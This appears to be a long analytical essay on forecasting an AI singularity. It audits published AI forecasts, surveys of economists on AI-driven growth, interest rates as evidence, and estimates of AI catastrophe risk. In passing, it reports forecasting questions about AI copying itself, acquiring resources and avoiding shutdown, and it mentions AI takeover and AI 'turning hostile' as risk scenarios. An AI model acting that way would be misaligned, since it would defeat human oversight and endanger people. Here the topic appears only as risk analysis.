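P(Y given S) is the probability that Y happens in a future that contains a singularity, not a measure of how much a singularity would change the chance of Y.

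Learning that a singularity will happen can raise the probability of an event that the singularity does not affect. Imagine 100 futures, 50 of which include a massive programme of building chip factories and power stations. A singularity happens in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the others. Suppose electricity production doubles in 90% of the futures with the building programme and 20% of those without it, whether or not there is a singularity. It then doubles in 38 (36 + 2) of the 50 singularity futures, or 76%, and in 17 (9 + 8) of the 50 others, or 34%. Electricity production doubles in 55 of the 100 futures overall, so a forecaster who learns that a singularity will happen should raise the probability of a doubling from 55% to 76%.

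The limits on P(Y) still hold, because they require only the conditional probability. But someone deciding whether to hasten or delay a singularity needs to know its causal effect on Y. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D lowers the risk of death only slightly.

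Dynomight criticises using conditional prediction markets to make decisions. In these markets, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers cancel all bets unless some condition is met. For example, traders might bet on whether there will be a nuclear war if the American president orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The price would reflect both the danger of the no-fly zone itself and what the order would reveal about the president's willingness to take other risks.

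The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed governing by such markets, thinks the problem is avoidable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he accepts that prices mislead when information arrives after traders set the price but before the decision. He suggests letting people with inside knowledge trade and announcing the decision's timing shortly beforehand. Choosing at random in some cases would also work, for the same reason that randomised trials do.

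These remedies suit a decision that one body makes at a known moment. A singularity would result from thousands of decisions by companies and governments over several years, and nobody can randomize whether it happens. Forecasters therefore must reason about causes directly by asking what else would be different in a world that had reached a singularity.

Alexander does this when he considers a pause in AI development. He gives a 15% chance that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one. For this estimate, he assumes that today's government changes its mind as if by magic, without the alarming events that would make it do so in reality. He gives about a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to such a pause before it is too late to stop AI.

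Before he considered a pause realistic, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. A 40% chance of a pause would cut that to 12% if a pause removed the danger. He keeps his estimate at roughly 20%, partly because he expects a pause mainly to postpone the danger. He also thinks pauses are more likely in worlds where AI develops slowly and with clear warnings. Those worlds would be safer even without a pause, so the pause would account for only part of their lower risk.

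### Auditing a published list

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives more than thirty probabilities. Ren and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the list in their newsletter, *AI and Its Consequences*, to make their views concrete enough to dispute. The list is long enough to check whether the probabilities are consistent with each other.

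| Deadline | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | AI can write a high-quality film script | 70% |
| 2028 election | AI is among voters' five most important issues | 45% |
| End of 2028 | AI is at least as big a political issue as abortion | 85% |
| End of 2029 | AI can make a whole high-quality film | 70% |
| End of 2040 | World economic output has doubled within four years | 75% |
| End of 2040 | Civilisation uses over 100 times as much energy as in 2025 | 40% |
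| Before 2040 | A therapy substantially slows or reverses ageing, if humanity still exists | 75% |
| 2060 | Historians agree that humanity faced a risk of catastrophe above 33% between 2025 and 2055 | 80% |

The two film forecasts are consistent with each other, but they require other high probabilities. A good film needs a good script, so a 70% chance of the film by the end of 2029 requires at least a 70% chance of the script by then. If the chance of the script has risen to 80% by that date, Ren and Khoja's forecasts imply an 88% chance that AI able to write the script can also make the film.

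The two political forecasts are consistent only if abortion is a fairly minor issue. AI matches abortion as an issue in 85 of 100 futures and is outside the top five issues in 55, so both must be true in at least 40. In those 40, abortion is outside the top five too. This is believable because voters often care more about the economy, immigration and crime.

Ren and Khoja give no probability for a singularity, P(S), but their 75% forecast of a four-year doubling of economic output by 2040 implies one. Such a doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries. Suppose the chance of the doubling without a singularity is 5%. P(S) must then be at least 0.70/0.95, or 74%, even if a singularity guarantees the doubling. If a singularity would bring it only 90% of the time, P(S) must be 82%. The forecast also requires at least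 a 75% chance that a singularity would lead to such growth, because the overall 75% is an average of the probabilities with and without a singularity, weighted by P(S). Anyone who thinks a singularity is more than 25% likely to leave most of the economy unchanged through 2040 must therefore reject the forecast, whatever their P(S).

The energy forecast is more extreme, because a hundredfold increase in 15 years requires growth of 36% a year. If such an increase always came with a doubling of output, Ren and Khoja's forecasts would imply a 53% chance of the increase given the doubling (0.40/0.75).

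The ageing forecast looks as probable as the doubling of output, but it is conditional on humanity's survival. Ren and Khoja explain that their other forecasts cover all possibilities, including some in which AI has replaced people. If someone gives humanity an 80% chance of surviving until 2040, a conditional probability of 75% puts the overall chance of the therapy between 60% and 80%. Anything above 60% comes from the chance that scientists develop the therapy and humanity then dies out before 2040.

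The forecast about historians also implies a minimum probability of a catastrophe that kills over 95% of the people alive in 2025. A forecaster's probability should equal the average estimate she expects better-informed people to reach. If there is an 80% chance that well-informed historians will put the risk above 33%, that average is at least 0.80 × 0.33, or 26%. Ren and Khoja should therefore put the risk at 26% or more, provided that they trust those historians, who may be AI systems. The section "What does a high estimate imply for forecasts of catastrophe and of government action?" considers such figures.

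None of these comparisons exposes a contradiction, but a reader could create one by multiplying probabilities from the list. Ren and Khoja also give a 70% chance that people or AI will have solved at least four of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Multiplying this by their probabilities for the doubling of output and the rise in energy use gives a 21% chance of all three. But they warn that their forecasts are strongly correlated, and the individual figures allow anything from 0% to 40%. The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because AI powerful enough to multiply energy use a hundredfold would probably have brought about the other two as well.

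### When P(Y given S) is unknown

All of these calculations require P(Y given S), and for many outcomes nobody has a good estimate of it. Suppose a forecaster can say only that P(Y given S) is between 10% and 90%. If P(S) is 50%, P(Y) could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Raising P(S) to 90% narrows that range only to between 9% and 91%, so a forecaster who is nearly certain of a singularity still knows almost nothing about how likely Y is.

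A high P(S) is most informative about outcomes close to the definition of a singularity, such as the pace of research. Economic growth is less certain, because it also depends on how quickly factories, laws and habits can change. Wages and the distribution of wealth depend on political choices, and people might make opposite choices after the same technical events.

For some outcomes, it isn't clear whether a singularity makes them more or less likely. Many people fear that AI will create a permanent underclass of people without work. Alexander gives only a 20% chance that such a class will last more than a generation, partly because he expects it to exist only from when AI takes people's jobs until a singularity either kills everyone or makes goods so abundant that supporting everyone is easy. He concedes that the owners of AI might keep the wealth for themselves. So one person who is 90%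 sure of a singularity could coherently give a lasting underclass a 10% chance, while another who is equally sure of a singularity could coherently give it an 80% chance.

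## Do economic forecasts and market prices agree with high estimates?

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal while the economy grows at roughly its usual pace. Their forecasts could conflict with a high probability of a singularity, or the economists could believe that even very powerful AI would change the economy slowly. To find out which, we need to know how much growth they would forecast if AI progressed fast.

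### A survey of AI progress and growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* contains such forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 colleagues collected them between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Most results combine the company staff and policy researchers into one group, "AI experts".

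Participants gave the probability that each of three scenarios would best match AI at the end of 2030:

- *Slow:* AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- *Moderate:* AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in days, weeks or months, and robots can work in any home or factory.

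The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%.

Participants then forecast the American economy, both overall and for each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth.

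| Group | Overall, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | If rapid, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The forecasts for 2025–29 are of little use for judging the effects of rapid progress, because that period ends almost a year before the date the scenarios describe. For the later period, which is a better test, economists and AI experts together expect growth of about 4% a year if progress is rapid. That is close to the American average from 1951 to 1973.

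Economists expect larger changes in work and wealth. About 62.6% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job or were looking for one in early 2025. The median economist expects this share to fall to 58.3% by 2050 overall, and to 55% if AI progress is rapid. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Unemployment would rise only to 6%, because most people who lose those jobs would stop looking for work. The richest tenth of households, who owned 71% of wealth in 2023, would own 80% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and workers' share of national income would fall from 55% to 45%.

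The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' distributions and found about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050 if progress was rapid.

### How close is the rapid scenario to a singularity?

The rapid scenario resembles a singularity in that AI completes years of research in months or less. But the scenario extends only to the end of 2030, and it does not require progress to keep accelerating, AI to become superintelligent, or people outside the laboratory to notice much change.

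Economists do not seem to expect faster research to transform technology. They usually measure technical progress by total factor productivity, or how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It has recently grown by about 1% a year. If AI could do years of research in months by 2030, as in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects it to grow by only 2.5% a year in the late 2040s.

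To be consistent with their survey answers, economists can give a singularity by the end of 2030 an average probability of at most 14%, because one that early would best match the rapid scenario. A singularity after 2030 could follow any of the three scenarios, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

Karger and colleagues did not ask economists how fast growth would be if there were a singularity, but their results limit the possible answers. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gives about a 10% chance that growth will exceed 7% in the late 2040s. If a third of rapid futures lead to a singularity, growth can exceed 7% in at most about 30% of those singularities, because a larger share would raise the overall chance above 10%. An economist who shares the median forecast but thinks a singularity would almost certainly bring growth above 7% must therefore believe that the rapid scenario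 seldom leads to one.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, argues that people who disagree about growth mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. If he is right, someone who expects AGI soon can't simply adopt the modest growth forecasts of economists who don't expect it.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts that differ by a factor of several hundred, but they describe very different kinds of AI. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, assuming it would affect only 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Goldman Sachs, which left out robots, expected about 1.5 points. Korinek and Suh assumed that AI could do all work within 20 years and got growth of about 18% a year. In Epoch AI's model, GATE, growth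 reaches 30% by 2035.

Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts into four parts.

| Source of variation | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 79% | 75% | 57% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5% | 5% | 3.5% |
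| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about how much the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement about AI progress accounts for almost none of it.

This result depends on the economists expecting growth to differ little between scenarios. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. The average of these forecasts, weighted by the economists' average probabilities for the scenarios, is 2.6%. If an economist raised the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 60% and kept the other two probabilities in proportion, the weighted average would rise only to 3.1%.

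A hypothetical example in the study's appendix gives a very different result. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% and 2.4%. Differences between the scenarios then account for 89% of the variance. The shares in the last two rows of the table are small because the economists' conditional forecasts are mild, so these shares can't be evidence that the forecasts are right.

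The method also limits the influence of the most extreme futures. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% when they pooled the distributions, to keep a few outliers from dominating the variance. A singularity could easily push growth above that cap.

Participants who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about what it will be able to do in 2045. The variance calculation counts this as disagreement about the economy, because the scenarios end in 2030. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have read the scenarios differently, but think this had little effect because the written explanations were broadly similar.

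### Did the forecasts pass a coherence check?

Karger and colleagues tested participants' forecasts for consistency and asked the experts and superforecasters to reconsider any that looked wrong. Their strictest test requires the overall forecast to lie between the lowest and highest forecasts for the three scenarios. For example, a forecast of 2% growth overall is inconsistent with forecasts of at least 2.5% in every scenario. The results for each question exclude participants who failed this test on it and did not revise their answers. After these exclusions, the main growth comparison included 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public.

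Another test compared the overall forecast with the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. It could flag almost no one, because the difference had to be more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% overall would pass unless the weighted average was below −10% or above 15%. A stricter test could flag people whose forecasts were consistent, because the weighted average of the scenario medians doesn't have to equal the overall median.

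The economists' combined figures would pass a much stricter version. For 2025–29, they expect 2.0% growth after slow progress, 2.6% after moderate progress and 3.3% after rapid progress:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.5%

This equals their overall forecast. The economists can therefore expect considerable AI progress and ordinary growth without contradicting themselves.

Karger and colleagues also asked participants to check for typing errors if they forecast growth below −2% or above 30%. Participants could keep such forecasts, and the whole process changed the results only slightly, usually towards more cautious figures. For example, economists' median growth forecast for 2025–29 given rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

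### A forecast of 32% a year

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, published very different answers in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). He no longer had his answers to this survey, so he used those he gave to similar questions from LEAP in February 2026. He put the probability of slow progress at 3%, moderate progress at 48% and rapid progress at 49%. His median forecast for 2030 to 2050 was growth of 32% a year, with an 80% range from 11% to 85%.

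At 32% a year, the economy would become about 260 times as large in 20 years, compared with 1.6 times as large at 2.5%. Even McCluskey's low figure of 11% would make it eight times as large.

His forecasts are consistent, but they imply that fast growth is likely even without rapid progress by 2030. He gives growth above 11% a 90% chance and rapid progress a 49% chance. Even if rapid progress guaranteed such growth, the other 41 percentage points would have to come from the 51% of futures with slow or moderate progress, so he must give such growth at least an 80% chance in those futures. He expects AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s in either case, and says a delay of a couple of years makes little difference by 2050.

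McCluskey's forecast also leaves at most a 10% probability for everything that could hold average growth below 11% until 2050, including a long pause in AI development, a major war, or AI that never replaces most workers. That seems too low for a forecast of two decades of growth that no developed economy has ever had.

### Fifteen percent growth without a singularity

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths for the American economy until 2030 but does not assign them probabilities. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic.

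In their model, the total gain in productivity is approximately the share of the economy's work that AI can help with, multiplied by how often people use it for that work and by how much it helps each time.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (natural logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
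| Product of the three | 1.2% | 5.4% | 24% |
| Extra economic output, from the full model | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |

A gain of 0.80 means a task becomes about 2.2 times as productive. Output rises by more than the product because higher returns also attract more investment.

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs are 34% higher.

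None of this requires a singularity, and the model can't produce one. It leaves out advances in robotics and some of the ways AI research can speed itself up. It also assumes that physical work limits how fast research can go, so AI's contribution to new ideas raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030.

The model helps explain why the surveyed economists expect so little growth from rapid progress. Growth of 3.3% a year instead of 2% would make the economy about 6.5% larger after five years, a smaller gain than in the model's substantial scenario. The economists' rapid scenario describes AI at least as capable as the AI in the model's extreme scenario, so they must expect people to use it for much less work or gain much less from each use.

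The data can't yet show who is right. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. The small effects on jobs so far are therefore about as likely under the extreme scenario as under the modest one, and should hardly change anyone's estimate.

### Why powerful AI might bring little growth

The most common reason economists gave for expecting modest growth was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity significantly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists several other reasons. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Ageing populations, lower immigration and trade wars may offset some of the gains. If many people stop working, output may fall. Several economists also noted that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

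Charles Jones, who helped write the Anthropic Institute scenarios, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he still expects it to have only a modest effect on growth in the medium term.

Part of the case for modest growth is that different kinds of work depend on each other. Korinek and colleagues assume that cheap work of one kind is a poor substitute for scarce work of another. Under the degree of substitution they assume, making a share s of all work free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s)², provided that workers can move to the remaining tasks. If AI did 30% of all work at no cost, output would roughly double. A doubling spread over five years adds about 15 percentage points to annual growth, while one spread over thirty years adds about 2.4. Economists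 who agree about what AI can do could therefore differ sixfold on how much it adds to annual growth, only because they expect different speeds of adoption.

McCluskey answers on Bayesian Investor that past technologies are a poor guide because AI could run new companies, which would not have to persuade existing staff to change how they work and could replace slower competitors. He also compares human-level AI to rapid population growth, since it would remove the shortage of workers that limits economies today. Growth might then depend on how fast factories could build robots, which he thinks could be well above 20% a year.

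His answer is strongest for work that AI can do entirely on a computer. It is weaker where a new company, whoever runs it, still needs land, electricity, permits or customers' trust. Slow adoption in the past is some evidence about those obstacles, but much less about how quickly AI could reorganise an office.

McCluskey also suspects that participants relied too heavily on past growth rates. Karger and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. McCluskey doubts that the AI company staff who took part were typical. The researchers compiled a list of about 2,200 staff, including duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. People who expected AI to transform the world soon may have been less willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire.

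Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* finds it hard to justify high confidence that explosive growth is either impossible or nearly certain. In GATE, adding obstacles such as cautious investors and workers who are slow to change jobs reduced growth less than Epoch AI had expected. Ege Erdil, who led the work on GATE, said he did not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the following ten years.

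### What interest rates should reveal

Market prices offer another test of high estimates, because investors lose money if their forecasts are wrong. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. Halperin is also one of Karger's co-authors.

They argue that interest rates would rise if people expected AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone, because in both cases people would save less and borrow more. Someone who lends money gives up spending now in order to spend more later. If she expects to be four times as rich in ten years, an extra dollar then will matter much less to her than a dollar now, so she will lend only at a high interest rate. If she expects AI to kill everyone before then, repayment is worth nothing to her, so she will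 also want to spend the money now.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and people discount the future by 1% a year out of impatience. The economy grows by 2% a year without a singularity and 15% with one, so after ten years it is 1.22 or 4.05 times as large. If P(S) is 40%, the value today of a dollar in ten years is

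(0.60/1.22 + 0.40/4.05) / 1.01^10 = $0.535

Paying 53.5 cents now for a dollar in ten years returns 6.5% a year. In the last column of the next table, a catastrophe that kills everyone within ten years replaces the singularity.

| Probability within ten years | Real interest rate if it brings 15% growth | Real interest rate if it kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
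| 20% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 6.5% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 8.8% | 12.9% |

In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2% a year above inflation. The model predicts a higher rate even with no chance of a singularity, so it can't convert the observed rate into a probability. Any probability inferred with the model would also change by more than ten percentage points if people discount the future by one percentage point more or less than assumed. Still, a rate near 2% is hard to reconcile with most investors expecting explosive growth or extinction within a decade.

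Changes in rates avoid some of this problem. In 2025 the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to see extreme outcomes as less likely. But the sample of releases was small and predates the evidence that changed many forecasters' minds in November 2026.

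### Objections to reading interest rates this way

A singularity might not make most people richer, whereas in the model above everyone is identical and shares fully in the growth. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output grows very fast while cognitive workers' wages fall behind. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have a reason to save more now, which pushes interest rates down.

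Money might also be worth more after a singularity than before it. If money could buy a much longer life, people might save for that even if they expected to be rich. Interest rates would then rise less, or might even fall.

Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks also move interest rates. AI can raise them even if no one expects a singularity, because building data centres requires a lot of capital. A rise in rates would therefore be ambiguous evidence that investors expect a singularity, and rates could fall even as that expectation grew.

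Finally, investors could be wrong. An investor who expects fast growth can profit by borrowing long-term at a fixed rate, but may have to wait years while others think the bet foolish. An investor who expects extinction can never collect winnings and benefits only from spending sooner. These obstacles make it easier for prices to stay wrong, but they aren't evidence that prices are wrong.

Bond prices are best treated as one more piece of evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a singularity within ten years a 50% chance. She thinks interest rates have a 60% chance of being low if one is coming, because investors might well fail to foresee it, and a 90% chance if none is. The likelihood ratio is two thirds, so low rates should reduce her estimate to 40%, unless she had already taken them into account.

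Share prices are harder to interpret. A company's shares are worth roughly next year's dividend divided by the difference between the interest rate and the dividend's growth rate. In the simple model, the interest rate is about one percentage point above the growth rate. If growth rises from 2% to 15%, the interest rate rises from 3% to 16%, the difference stays the same, and so does the price of shares relative to dividends. A rising stock market is therefore weak evidence that investors expect explosive growth. High share prices for AI companies suggest that investors expect them to make large profits from AI, which they could do without a singularity.

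### Which forecasts contradict each other?

The economists' median growth forecast of 2.5% does not rule out a high P(S). In the earlier example with growth of 2% or 15%, a median of 2.5% corresponds to a P(S) of about 28%. Their 90th percentile forecast, which is 5% for the late 2040s, is more informative. It means the median economist sees about a 10% chance of growth above 5%. The highest P(S) consistent with that depends on how a singularity would affect growth.

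| Chance of growth above 5% in the late 2040s, given a singularity by then | Highest possible P(S) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

It is incoherent to accept the economists' growth forecast, give a singularity by 2045 a 60% chance, and think that a singularity would very probably bring growth above 5% in those years. Lowering the chance of such growth, given a singularity, to 15% makes the three beliefs coherent, but anyone who does so has to explain how AI could transform the world while the economy grows so slowly.

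One possible explanation is timing, since growth in the late 2040s could be ordinary if a singularity happened in 2033 and the resulting boom ended by 2045. The economy would still be enormous by then, so a forecast of its size in 2050 would show whether the forecaster expected a boom. Another possible explanation is that official statistics might miss much of the change, for example if AI made valuable services free. Neither explanation reconciles a high estimate with a forecast that both the size of the economy and people's lives will be ordinary in 2050.

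Some people who expect a lot from AI also doubt that P(Y given S) is high. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at only about 50%, even if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. A forecaster who agrees and gives such AI a 60% chance would put the chance of explosive growth at only about 30%, assuming it would not happen without such AI.

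A forecaster with a high P(S) can consistently disagree with the bond market, because she may think investors are mistaken. But if she gives explosive growth within ten years a 60% chance and still considers 2% a fair return on a ten-year loan, she must think an extra dollar would be worth nearly as much to her after the boom as before it.

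## What does a high estimate imply for forecasts of catastrophe and of government action?

A high probability of a singularity does not by itself imply a high probability of catastrophe. Suppose, for simplicity, that an AI catastrophe can happen only if there is a singularity. Then P(catastrophe) = P(S) × P(catastrophe given S). The table shows the result for different values of these two probabilities.

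| P(S) | If P(catastrophe given S) is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 3% | 15% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 6% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 9% | 45% |

Raising P(S) from 30% to 60% only doubles the risk of catastrophe, but two people who agree that P(S) is 60% can still have estimates of that risk that differ by a factor of fifty.

Forecasts also define "catastrophe" very differently. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions. Damage of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Other forecasts variously use the death of a tenth of humanity, human extinction, or an AI takeover, even one that kills nobody.

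### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to find out why people disagree so much about AI risk. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 worried domain experts read, debated and made forecasts. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

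The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

The groups agreed that powerful AI was likely by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. If only such AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the risk given powerful AI was about 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12% / 90%) and 23% for the concerned group (20% / 88%), about 170 times as high.

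However, AI could become powerful without causing a singularity. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics evidently expected AI to become very capable without transforming the world soon afterwards. They may have had a low P(S) as well as a low P(catastrophe given S), and the study can't separate the two.

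Rosenberg and colleagues tested several other explanations for the disagreement. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little. One of the best questions participants found for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

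Longer-term expectations mattered more. The groups disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. But the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, close to the concerned group's 40%. The sceptics spread this risk over many centuries, while the concerned group put most of it before 2100.

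This came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Neither assumption is easy to test by 2030, which may be why the debate changed so few minds.

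The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the two medians don't show how common either view was.

### Newer estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed members of the LEAP panel in May and June 2026 on the chance that AI would cause more than 10% of people to die within five years. The survey used scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress by 2030 like those in the survey of economists. The table adds the experts' overall forecasts and those of four leading AI models, which come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

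| AI catastrophe by | Experts, slow progress | Experts, rapid progress | Experts, overall | AI models, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% | 12.3% |

The experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely as slow progress does. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that fast progress leaves less time for laws and institutions to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

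Someone who accepts the panel's figures can put the risk by 2050 at no more than about 5%, even if they are certain of rapid progress. To reach 20%, they must believe such progress would be more dangerous than the panel does.

A singularity could still be more dangerous than the 5% suggests, because that figure covers all futures with rapid progress by 2030, some of which may not include a singularity. If a third of them did, and all the risk of catastrophe were in that third, the probability of catastrophe given a singularity would be 15%.

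The AI models gave higher estimates than the experts, but their estimates also varied, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Each model's estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than the model had forecast.

### Why an earlier date can raise the risk

So far, P(catastrophe given S) has been a fixed number, but it may depend on when the singularity happens. In 2022 Christiano guessed about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. He asked a commenter who expected one sooner which of his own other views he should change if he adopted the earlier dates. The exchange was under a post on where he agreed and disagreed with a more pessimistic view of AI risk.

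The commenter thought most of his views would survive. But if Christiano gave a singularity by 2030 a 50% chance, he should also expect

- a faster transition once AI began to have large effects
- less competent responses from governments and society
- a greater chance that one project would pull far ahead of the others
- less success for treaties and policy
- less progress in understanding and aligning AI systems
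- fewer accidents that were alarming enough to be useful warnings

All of these would raise the risk. The commenter also described the world of 2035 that Christiano's dates seemed to imply. People would still be in charge of vast numbers of cheap, clever AI systems that lacked a few crucial skills. Minor disasters would have alerted politicians, treaties would probably exist, and safety researchers would have had 13 more years to work. The commenter gave that world a better than even chance of turning out well, but did not expect it to come about.

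Suppose a singularity by 2030 carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and one between 2031 and 2040 carries 20%. With Christiano's 2022 probabilities of 15% and 25% for a singularity in those two periods, the chance of a singularity by 2040 that leads to catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.20, or 11%. Dividing this by the 40% chance of a singularity by 2040 gives a 27.5% probability of catastrophe if a singularity happens by then.

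If the chance of a singularity by 2030 rises to 50%, with another 20% for the following decade, the chance of catastrophe becomes 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20, or 24%. The probability of catastrophe given a singularity by 2040 rises to 24/70, or 34%. The chance of catastrophe grows by a factor of 2.2, compared with 1.75 for the chance of a singularity by 2040, because more of the probability now falls before 2030, when the risk is higher. If the evidence for earlier dates also suggests a faster transition, the 40% risk assigned to a singularity by 2030 should rise too, which would further increase the total.

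An earlier singularity could also be less dangerous in some ways. An AI system that turned hostile in 2028 would have fewer robots and data centres to use than one that did so in 2040. It would also be more like today's systems, so their behaviour would be better evidence of how it would act. According to Patel, one of the main disputes in Kokotajlo and Erdil's debate on the subject was how much it matters that current AI systems seem "pretty nice". And extra years reduce the risk only if people use them well. Still, most of the safeguards on the commenter's list take years to build, so an earlier date probably raises the risk overall.

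### Christiano's estimate for the next year

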